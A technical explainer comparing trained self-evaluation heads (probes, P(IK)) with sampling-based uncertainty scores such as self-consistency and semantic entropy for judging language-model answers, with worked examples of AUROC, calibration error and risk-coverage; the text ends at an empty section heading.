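# Self-evaluation heads and sampling-based uncertainty as ways to judge a language model's answers

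## The two ways of scoring an answer and how a score is judged

A large language model is a program that continues a text, and people use it to answer questions by giving it a question to continue from. The answer is fluent whether or not it is right, and the person asking usually has no reference answer to check it against. They need a score, which is a number for how far to trust the answer.

Researchers produce such a number in two main ways. One is a self-evaluation head, a small trained network that takes the language model's internal activations as input and outputs an estimated probability that the answer is correct. The simplest head, usually a logistic regression, is called a probe. The other is sampling-based uncertainty, which involves randomly sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how much they disagree.

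### One question by both routes

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. When asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein, but at other times, under identical instructions, it wrongly answered KRAS G12D, a different mutant.

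A language model handles text as tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Each token passes through a stack of processing stages called layers (Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28). At every layer, the model computes a long vector of numbers for that token, called its hidden state. From the last hidden state, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Sampling means picking the token at random in proportion to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Near 0, the software almost always picks the most likely token. At 1, it uses the model's own probabilities, and higher values make the probabilities more even.

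Now suppose the model has written "KRAS G12D". For the head, software saves one of the hidden states the model computed along the way, say the vector *h* at a middle layer for the last token of the answer. A probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights *w* and the offset *b* come from earlier training on other questions, typically ones with answers already marked right or wrong. The score is *p*, for example 0.35. The probe can also read the state at the end of the question, before the model answers, as in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026).

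In the sampling approach, the user asks the model the same question ten times at a temperature well above 0. If seven answers name G12C and three name G12D, the self-consistency score, which is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, is 0.7. This requires no training or marked answers, but a person or program must decide that "KRAS G12C" and "it blocks the G12C mutant of KRAS" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, the best-known sampling score, also depends on grouping answers by meaning. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth. If all ten answers had wrongly named G12D, the score would have been 1.0.

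In this example, the 0.35 is a score for one particular answer, while the 0.7 is a score for the question, or at most for the majority answer, and the user's G12D answer is in the minority. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two targets. The first is whether this response is correct, which is either 0 or 1, and the second is how often the model gets this question right over many draws, which can be anything in between. If the true rate is 0.7, a score of 0.7 is perfect for the question, but its expected squared error against single answers is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, all of which comes from random variation between draws. The rate is useful for deciding whether to send a question to this model at all, but someone who already has an answer wants to know whether that answer is correct.

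### Why the model's own probabilities are not enough

A language model already computes a probability for every token, and the product of these probabilities over an answer is the probability of that exact string. But users care about what the string means. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) shows the problem with the capital of France. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy of this distribution, a standard measure of how spread out it is, is 0.94. It would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". Merging the two strings that mean Paris lowers the entropy to 0.33, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

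Length also distorts an answer's probability. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a factor below 1, so a long correct sentence gets a lower probability than a short one. Researchers often compensate by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens. Farquhar and colleagues describe this correction as having some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

### Who can use which method

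A self-evaluation head needs the model's hidden states, which are available to anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware and to the company that runs a closed model. A customer who receives only text through a commercial interface can't use a head unless a second, open model reads the closed model's answer and a probe reads the second model's hidden states (a cross-model probe). Measuring agreement among sampled answers requires only text. OpenAI's interface gave Farquhar and colleagues neither output probabilities nor hidden states for GPT-4, so they grouped the sampled answers by meaning and computed the entropy from the number of answers in each group. They could not run their probe baseline on GPT-4.

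Some commercial interfaces offer an intermediate level of access, providing token probabilities but not hidden states. This access matters for one of two scores that take little compute and appear as baselines in nearly every comparison.

| Score | What it needs from the model | Marked answers needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation head | Hidden states | Usually, to train the head |
| Agreement among samples | Text | No |
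| Verbalized confidence | Text | No |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | No, though a few in the prompt help |

### Two cheap scores: asking the model

The obvious way to score an answer is verbalized confidence, where the prompt asks the model for an answer and a score from 0 to 100. Small models tend to give a number near 100 whatever the question. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested verbalized confidence with a three-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model's average stated confidence was 98.8%, but it got 65.1% of the problems right.

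The number a model gives also depends on how it is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three forms: a percentage, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. Of 15,000 stated percentages, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in 26.8% of those cases the same model passed when given the option. The rank correlation between the percentages and the labels was 0.13 (1 would mean the same ordering, 0 no relation). The three forms therefore do not seem to measure the same underlying quantity. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence.

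*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), which scores an answer without asking the model to write a number. The prompt gives the model the question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability that the model gives to "(A)" as the next token, which takes one extra pass through the model to compute. With no worked examples in the prompt, the scores bunched around 50%. Adding examples helped, and for short answers so did showing five sampled answers next to the one being judged, though this makes P(True) partly a sampling method.

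"P(True)" now refers to several procedures, so figures for it from different papers are often not comparable. Farquhar and colleagues use the version with sampled alternatives and put up to 20 marked examples in the prompt. Yang and colleagues show the model only the question and ask whether it can answer.

P(True) and the stated percentage both tend to be higher when an answer appears as the model's own, but this bias is simple to reduce. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented identical answers to six open-weight models, once as the model's own earlier reply and once as something the user had written. On average, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher in the model's own turn, and the stated percentage was 18 points higher. The gap varies a great deal, and the stated percentage of the 70-billion-parameter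 Llama moved by less than two points. Moving the answer into the user's turn takes no extra compute, and a comparison that skips this step makes the baselines look worse than necessary.

### Ranking: AUROC

A good confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and its values match how often the answers are correct. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

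If two correct answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.2, there are four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is three out of four, or 0.75.

On this measure, verbalized confidence looks much better in recent reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models of this kind on 17 tasks. A single stated confidence reached an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in the sciences and 0.69 in the humanities. Self-consistency over eight full chains of reasoning reached 0.79, 0.76 and 0.71, a clear gain in mathematics but a small one elsewhere. Averaging the confidences stated in those eight runs did slightly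 better than self-consistency. By contrast, Hobelsberger and colleagues measured only 0.55 for stated confidence with the small Llama model on GSM8K, barely above chance, so a head that beats verbalized confidence on a model like that has beaten a very weak baseline.

One weakness of AUROC is that someone must first sort the answers into right and wrong. For free text, this often means measuring word overlap with a reference and choosing a cut-off. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, varied the cut-off for GPT-3.5 on trivia questions. Although the scores themselves stayed the same, the plain probability of the answer ranked below the other scores when the cut-off was under 0.2 and above them when it was over 0.8.

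### Calibration

A score is calibrated if, among all answers that receive 0.7, 70% are right. To put a number on the failure, researchers sort the answers into bins by score, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With *N* answers in *M* bins, this is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

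Here |*Bₘ*| is the number of answers in bin *m*. A score can rank answers perfectly and still have a very poor ECE. If the four scores above were 0.99 and 0.98 for the correct answers and 0.97 and 0.96 for the wrong ones, every correct answer would score higher than every wrong one, so the AUROC would be 1. But with ten equal bins, all four would fall into the top bin, where average confidence is 0.975 and accuracy is 0.5. The ECE would be 0.475, and a user who took the scores at face value would greatly overestimate the answers' accuracy.

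The opposite failure, which is easier to miss, is a score that is well calibrated but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If all four answers get a score of 0.5, the calibration error is zero but the AUROC is only 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues found a mild version of this in real data. On 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly, recalibrated verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.037, while agreement among ten samples had 0.070. Verbal confidence had the lower error because it stayed close to the overall success rate. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalizes both kinds of failure. Lower is better, and agreement scored 0.147 against 0.171 for verbal confidence. A probe that they had trained to predict disagreement among samples, rather than correctness, scored 0.152. Always answering "28%"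 would have scored about 0.202.

ECE also changes with the number of bins. In that comparison, the probe's ECE was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten. ECE also applies only to scores from 0 to 1, and semantic entropy can exceed 1; Huang and colleagues recorded values above 100. This restriction is the main reason comparisons between heads and sampling mostly report AUROC.

Bad calibration is much easier to repair than bad ranking. Given some marked answers, one can fit a rising curve that maps raw scores to observed accuracy, which leaves the ranking almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues did this for the confidence that Qwen3-8B stated on trivia questions, and its Brier score against the model's true success rates fell from 0.246 to 0.166. Remapping can't fix a score that ranks badly, because the score lacks the information needed to rank the answers correctly. Fitting the curve also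 requires marked answers, so a method that otherwise needs none loses that advantage.

### Risk and coverage

In practice, a system usually shows the answers that score above a threshold and withholds the rest or sends them to a person. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and risk is the error rate among those kept. In order of score, the first set of four answers runs 0.9 (correct), 0.7 (wrong), 0.6 (correct), 0.2 (wrong). Keeping only the top answer gives a coverage of 25% and a risk of zero. Keeping two gives 50% and one half, keeping three gives 75% and one third, and keeping all four gives 100% and one half. The risk-coverage curve plots these pairs over all thresholds. Some papers instead report accuracy, which is one minus the risk, among the most confident *X*% of answers.

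Risk depends on the model as well as on the score. If the model is right 95% of the time, even a random score yields a risk of about 5% at any coverage, so risk figures are comparable only for the same model on the same questions. However, risk measures performance at the threshold someone will actually set, whereas AUROC averages over thresholds. Farquhar and colleagues scored 150 factual claims from biographies written by GPT-4. Their entropy score had a higher AUROC than P(True), and the claims it kept were more accurate when less than a fifth were discarded. When more were discarded, P(True) did slightly better.

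## Measuring uncertainty by drawing several answers

Sampling-based scores differ in how they turn the *N* answers drawn for one question into a number. Self-consistency uses only the votes for the most common answer, while semantic entropy also depends on how the remaining votes are spread.

### Self-consistency

Researchers first used self-consistency to get better answers, not to score them. The model works through a problem *N* times, software keeps only the final answer from each attempt, and the most common answer wins. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, report that a three-billion-parameter Llama model solved 73.1% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt and 83.9% by majority vote over 16 attempts. The winner's share of the votes can then serve as a confidence score:

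$$\mathrm{SC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

Here *â* is the most common answer, and the bracket counts 1 for each sampled answer *aᵢ* that matches it.

To judge a particular answer, one can count the samples that match it instead of those that match the most common answer. The choice made little difference when Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, tried both on single responses to mathematics problems. With eight samples, the most common answer's share reached an average AUROC of 0.878, and the response's own share reached 0.867. On GSM8K alone, the response's own share did slightly better, at 0.856 compared with 0.849.

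### Semantic entropy

Grouping free-text answers by meaning requires a rule for when two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues use entailment: one statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Two answers share a meaning if each entails the other. The test runs in both directions because "in Paris, near the Seine" entails "in Paris" but not the reverse. A small classifier labels each ordered pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Kuhn and colleagues put the question before each answer because the single word "Paris" isn't a statement and so can't entail anything.

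The version of semantic entropy that works from text alone has four steps:

1. Draw *N* answers to the question.
2. Let the first answer start a group. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group, add it to the first group where entailment holds both ways, and start a new group if there is none.
3. Divide the size of each group by *N* to get its share, *pⱼ*.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares:

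$$H = -\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j$$

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.3065 + 0.3612 + 0.2303, or about 0.898 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Three equal groups would give ln 3, or 1.099, and ten different answers would give ln 10, or 2.303. If all ten answers are the same, the only share is 1 and the entropy is 0, whether that answer is right or wrong.

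Self-consistency for the groups of six, three and one is 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if the four answers outside the largest group all differed, but the entropy would rise to 1.228. Entropy therefore distinguishes a model whose answers fall into a few groups from one whose answers are widely scattered.

Kuhn and colleagues found that the number of groups alone helps predict whether the model is right. They drew ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the answers formed 1.89 groups on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The number of groups had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, the gap was wider, with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.77.

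### Which number to divide by

Anyone implementing semantic entropy from the papers should check the divisor. Entropy is the average of −ln *p* over all answers, where *p* is the probability of an answer's group, so a group with six answers must count six times as much as a group with one. The estimator that Kuhn and colleagues print adds up −ln *p* once per group and divides by the number of groups, which weights every group equally. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives 1.339, which is above the maximum entropy for three groups (ln 3, or about 1.099).

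The error also changes how questions rank by uncertainty. A nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.325, and an even split has 0.693. The printed estimator gives 1.204 for the nine-to-one split and 0.693 for the even one, so the question with nearly unanimous answers looks more uncertain. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) gives the correct version for counts, with each group's size divided by *N*.

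A user who has token probabilities can use them instead of counts. They add up the probabilities of the distinct strings in each group, rescale the sums to total 1, and compute the entropy. Ciosek and colleagues compared counts with string probabilities on three open models and four question sets. With five samples, the average AUROC over the twelve combinations was 0.765 for plain counts, 0.745 for string probabilities and 0.765 for length-corrected string probabilities. A user who gets only text therefore loses little by counting, at least with five samples. With two samples, string probabilities did slightly better than counts, at 0.696 against 0.677.

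### Choosing the number of samples, the temperature and the entailment model

Drawing ten samples is common but gives only a rough picture of what the model might answer. An answer with a probability of 0.1 has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of not appearing in ten samples, compared with 59% in five and 12% in twenty. Unanimous samples are also weaker evidence of consistency than they look, because a model that gives one answer 74% of the time will still give it in all ten samples about one time in twenty.

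Entropy estimated from a few samples is too low on average because the samples can miss some of the possible answers. Suppose the model's true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the true entropy is 0.898. Two samples agree 46% of the time, giving an estimate of 0, and otherwise give ln 2, or 0.693. The average estimate is 0.374, less than half the true value. With ten samples, the average estimate is roughly 0.1 too low. A threshold chosen with ten samples will therefore accept too many answers if someone later cuts the number to three.

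Small samples also produce many ties. With two samples, self-consistency can only be 0.5 or 1, so it can't rank questions with the same score.

Temperature changes the distribution that the samples are drawn from. For an answer that is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares the model's probabilities and rescales them. The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.594. Rare answers then seldom appear in the samples. Higher temperatures make them more common but also produce more mistakes on questions the model would normally get right. Kuhn and colleagues measured both effects on TriviaQA and got the best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. Ciosek and colleagues, following the set-up of Farquhar and colleagues, used a temperature of 0.1 for the answer being judged and 1.0 for the samples. This suits a system that shows users a nearly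 deterministic answer and draws the samples only to check it.

The exact temperature may not matter much. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested a related score that also starts from grouped samples in *Clustered Self-Assessment*. Changing the temperature between 0.25 and 1.0 changed the AUROC by at most 0.017 across seven open models and two question sets. However, a threshold on the raw entropy holds only for the temperature used to set it.

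Mistakes by the entailment model change the entropy. If ten answers mean the same and the model wrongly separates one of them, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.325. If it splits them in half, the entropy rises to 0.693. Wrongly merging two meanings hides a real disagreement. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand to check their entailment model, a version of the language model DeBERTa, and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. These answers are short and factual, and the accuracy may not carry over to long or technical ones.

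A bigger classifier doesn't seem to help on short answers. Cao and colleagues replaced theirs with two larger versions, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.007. They also tried grouping answers by the similarity of their embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. With a well-chosen similarity threshold, this worked almost as well as grouping by entailment. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the best threshold gave an AUROC of 0.833 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, against 0.850 for entailment. Fixing the number of groups in advance did much worse, at 0.734 or below, probably because it forces a split even when all the answers agree.

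The grouping step has to compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group. For ten answers, if the groups of six, three and one appear in that order, this takes 12 comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. Generating the answers takes most of the computing.

### Agreement in reasoning models

Each sample from a reasoning model is a complete chain of reasoning, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens long, so it matters more how much each extra sample helps. Del and colleagues measured this in March 2026 on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They generated ten chains for every question in their 17 tasks and repeatedly drew random subsets of two, five and eight chains. For each subset they computed self-consistency and the average confidence stated in the chains that reached the majority answer, then took the plain average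 of the two. The table gives the AUROC of each of the three measures, averaged over models and tasks.

| Subject and score | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: agreement | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics: verbalized confidence | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics: average of the two | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Sciences: agreement | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
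| Sciences: verbalized confidence | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Sciences: average of the two | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities: agreement | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities: verbalized confidence | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| Humanities: average of the two | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three subject areas, the average of the two signals with two samples beats either signal alone with eight. This also holds in 14 of the 17 tasks. The exceptions are law, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the competition problems of AIME. On AIME, eight-sample agreement reached 0.900 and the two-sample average reached 0.895, but this difference means little because AIME has only 60 problems.

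The arithmetic helps explain why two samples work so well. If both chains agree and their average stated confidence is 0.9, the combined score is 0.95. If they disagree, the software picks one answer at random, and with a stated confidence of 0.9 the score is 0.70. As long as the stated confidences are above 0.5, every question on which the chains agree ranks above every question on which they disagree, and stated confidence sorts the questions within each group. Del and colleagues also found that the two signals were least correlated at small sample sizes and in mathematics, which is where combining them helped most. The exact weighting made little difference, so a user doesn't need marked answers to tune it.

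Agreement between samples is on its own the weaker signal in most of these tasks, and Del and colleagues suggest a reason. A model that answers briefly gives one candidate per sample, so its uncertainty shows up as differences between samples. A reasoning model can write out several candidates within one chain, check them and discard all but one. Separate chains may then reach the same answer, and a count of final answers would miss much of the uncertainty within each chain.

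Del and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they ran gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology questions. For the same number of tokens, agreement was a much weaker signal at high effort, while verbalized confidence stayed strong. However, the same number of tokens produces many more samples at low effort, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of long reasoning.

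The individual results suggest that question difficulty also matters. On the easy GSM8K problems, agreement in Qwen3-30B-A3B had an AUROC of 0.570 with two samples and only 0.597 with eight. On the much harder AIME problems, agreement over eight samples had an average AUROC of 0.900 across the three models, compared with 0.817 for verbalized confidence. Part of that gap comes from the wording of the confidence prompt, since a simpler prompt substantially raised the AUROC of verbalized confidence on AIME.

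### Stopping early

One way to use fewer samples is to stop once the result is clear. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier rule, Adaptive Consistency, that uses only the vote counts of the two leading answers, *v₁* and *v₂*. It computes the probability that the leader would stay ahead with unlimited sampling, using a Beta distribution with parameters *v₁* + 1 and *v₂* + 1. With a threshold of 0.95, sampling stops after four identical answers, because the probability is 0.938 after three and 0.969 after four. If one answer differs, the leader needs six votes.

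Kim and colleagues added the model's token-level confidence to this rule. They accept the first answer if the model's confidence stays high enough even in the least confident stretches of its reasoning. Otherwise, they give confident samples extra votes. With Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K, their method used 71% less computing than always drawing 16 samples, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 92.0%. The vote-counting rule alone saved 62%. Savings were smaller on harder questions. With the small Llama model on Omni-Math, a set of olympiad-level problems, the method saved 22%, and accuracy fell from 16.1% to 15.3%.

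These figures measure the accuracy of the chosen answer and don't show whether the vote share is still a good confidence score. Four votes out of four and sixteen out of sixteen both give a self-consistency of 1, though the second is much stronger evidence. Someone who stops sampling early and wants a confidence score should record the number of samples alongside the vote share.

### Bayesian estimation of semantic entropy

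Ciosek and colleagues estimate the entropy from fewer samples. Plain counting assigns zero probability to answers that weren't sampled. Their method starts from a prior, a distribution over the probabilities that each meaning might have, and updates it with the samples.

Suppose the answers to a question can have one of three meanings, and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely at the start. The expected entropy is then 0.83 nats. After two answers with the same meaning, plain counting gives an entropy of 0, but the Bayesian estimate falls only to 0.78 because two samples are very little evidence.

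The probabilities of the sampled strings add much more information. If the model gives the string "Paris" a probability of 0.95, the meaning "Paris" has at least that probability, since other strings with the same meaning can only add to it. With three possible meanings, the entropy is then at most 0.23. The method can therefore give a useful estimate from a single sample, without an entailment model.

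In practice nobody knows how many meanings a question allows. Ciosek and colleagues estimated a distribution for that number from 200 training questions per dataset, which need no marks for right or wrong. They also let the number of samples vary, drawing more while the variance of the entropy estimate is above a chosen limit. (Their paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, which would end the sampling while the estimate is still poor.)

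The method needed 41% fewer samples on average to match the AUROC of earlier estimators of semantic entropy, so it would need about six samples where they needed ten. The benefit is concentrated at very small numbers of samples. With the number fixed at two, the method's AUROC averaged 0.749 over the same twelve combinations of model and question set, against 0.677 for plain counting. At five samples, the averages were 0.781 and 0.765. With the strongest of the three models, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral, P(True) or the plain probability of the answer beat the two-sample Bayesian estimate on two of the four question sets. The method also needs token probabilities, so not everyone who can count answers can use it.

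### Turning the samples into a multiple-choice question

P(True) can work better when the model also sees some sampled answers, and Cao and colleagues build on this by turning the samples into a multiple-choice question. They draw a few answers in addition to the one being judged, group them all by meaning, and list one answer from each group as an option, followed by "None of the above". The score for the answer being judged is the probability the model gives to its letter.

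With two extra samples, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.924 on TriviaQA across seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Semantic entropy averaged 0.784 with two extra samples and 0.835 with eight. On Natural Questions, increasing the extra samples from two to eight raised the new score's AUROC only from 0.837 to 0.841.

The samples need to be grouped by meaning. When Cao and colleagues listed the raw samples as options, the AUROC of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Natural Questions fell from 0.850 to 0.741, because options with the same meaning split the probability. Without any samples, the method is close to P(True), which scored 0.785.

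The same experiments show that sampling does not always beat a simpler score. On TriviaQA, the plain probability of the answer string, which takes no extra samples, had an average AUROC of 0.884, well above that of semantic entropy with eight extra samples. The answers were short, so phrasing and length distorted their probabilities less than they would in longer text. For short factual answers, this score is worth trying before drawing extra samples if token probabilities are available.

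### Asking again at the end of one chain

Yu and colleagues (August 2026) use a single complete chain of reasoning and repeat only the last step. Software removes the model's answer but keeps the reasoning, appends "The final answer is" and lets the model complete the sentence. The reasoning is already in memory, so the model generates only a few more tokens. On mathematics problems, the second answer matched the first in 87.6% of correct chains and 24.7% of incorrect ones.

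The match alone gives an AUROC of 0.751. Yu and colleagues raise this to 0.834 by including the probabilities of the tokens in the second answer, and to 0.894 by also including a profile of how token probabilities and entropies changed over the original chain. Self-consistency over eight full chains reached 0.878 on the same problems. The combined score took 1.02 times as long as generating one answer, while self-consistency took 2.39 times as long. Most of the combined score's advantage came from GSM8K, where it reached 0.896 and self-consistency reached 0.849. Self-consistency was slightly better on two of the five problem sets, MATH500 and Minerva.

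The second answer depends on the reasoning. Substituting the reasoning from a different problem lowered the AUROC of the repeated-answer signal from 0.834 to 0.681. With eight chains already available, adding the repeated answer and the token profile to the vote raised the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.916.

But Yu and colleagues' method requires answers marked right or wrong to train the logistic regression that combines its measurements, while self-consistency requires none. Their regression resembles a probe, except that its inputs are token probabilities and a comparison of two answers instead of hidden states. The results also vary with the model and the questions. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on about 295 MATH500 problems, the full method scored 0.803, far below its average of 0.931 on that problem set. Yu and colleagues describe its transfer to subjects outside mathematics as mixed.

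## Building a self-evaluation head

Building a self-evaluation head requires choosing which of the model's activations to feed it and how much of the model to train with it. Kadavath and colleagues built one of the earliest heads in 2022, alongside P(True). It outputs the probability that the model knows the answer, called P(IK) for "I know".

### P(IK), an early trained head

The P(IK) head reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. To make the labels, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and checked each against the reference answer. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". The loss on those 30 copies is lowest when the head outputs 20/30, so the head learns to predict a success rate from yes-or-no labels. They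 trained the whole language model along with the head, including all 52 billion parameters of their largest model.

A model can have a high success rate on a question without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, which a model would get right about three times in four by picking numbers at random.

They trained one version of the head on trivia questions alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a task in which the model supplies a missing word in a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC of both versions for the 52-billion-parameter model.

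| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-only head did better than chance on every new task, but its probabilities were often badly off. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to almost everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

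The head's output also depended on information in the prompt. P(IK) was 18% for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the prompt included the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the head had been trained on questions without articles.

### Training a logistic probe

A logistic probe leaves the language model untouched. Training changes only the weights *w* and the offset *b* that turn a hidden state *h* into the score *p*. It looks for the values that give the lowest cross-entropy loss over *N* marked answers, where *yᵢ* is 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong:

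$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

The loss is largest for confident mistakes. A wrong answer with a score of 0.6 adds 0.92 to the sum, and one with a score of 0.9 adds 2.30.

Suppose the hidden state has three numbers, *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), and the current weights are *w* = (0.4, 0.3, −0.6) with *b* = 0.1. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.3, which the probe converts to *p* = 0.574. If the answer was wrong, *y* = 0 and the loss is −ln(1 − *p*) = 0.854. The slope of the loss for each weight is (*p* − *y*) times the matching number in *h*, which gives 1.149, −0.574 and 0.287. The slope for *b* is 0.574. Subtracting a tenth of each slope from the matching value gives *w* = (0.285, 0.357, −0.629) and *b* = 0.043. The same answer now scores 0.485, and its loss falls to 0.664. Training repeats such steps over all the marked answers until the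 loss stops improving.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and there can easily be fewer marked answers than that. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), each hidden state has 2,560 numbers, but there are only 444 programming tasks. A probe with that many weights can fit its training answers perfectly and still be useless on new ones.

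*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a practical recipe to guard against this. It puts all the features on the same scale, compresses them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, and fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It chooses the number of components and the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest. All answers to one question stay on the same side of each split, so that the probe can't do well in testing by recognizing questions it has already seen.

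### Which layer and which token

Researchers usually choose a layer by training a separate probe on each one and comparing the probes' AUROCs. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the AUROC formed a broad plateau over the upper-middle layers, peaking at layer 23. The performance of a probe that read layers 23 and 24 together was statistically indistinguishable from that of a probe that read layer 23 alone. With a plateau like that, the choice of layer within it hardly matters. The comparison should use questions set aside for it, because the best of several dozen layers will look better than it is on the questions used to choose it.

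The choice of token needs more care. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) lists two common options: the last token, whose hidden state can draw on everything before it, and the average over all tokens of the response. Suppose the model writes "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D. Doctors prescribe it for lung cancer." The mistake is in "G12D", but the last token belongs to a correct sentence about the drug's use. An average would include the tokens with the mistake, but all the other tokens would dilute their effect.

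*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) looks for the signal at the exact answer instead. A language model, given a separate prompt, tries up to five times to extract the short answer from the long one, and software checks that the extracted text appears in the long answer. The probe can then read the first or last token of the short answer, or the token just before or after that answer.

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) approximates this with less compute by reading the last token of the first sentence. It avoids the end of the output on the grounds that repetition and topic drift often corrupt the hidden state there. In the Sotorasib example, this would put the probe right after "G12D". The method depends on the model giving its answer early, so it doesn't suit a reasoning model that works through thousands of tokens first.

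A probe's score may also be meaningless at positions unlike those in its training data. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that probes trained on last tokens confidently label mid-statement words such as "the", "city" and "of" as true or false, before the statement makes a claim. This is a problem for anyone who wants to show a running score as the text appears.

### Before or after the answer

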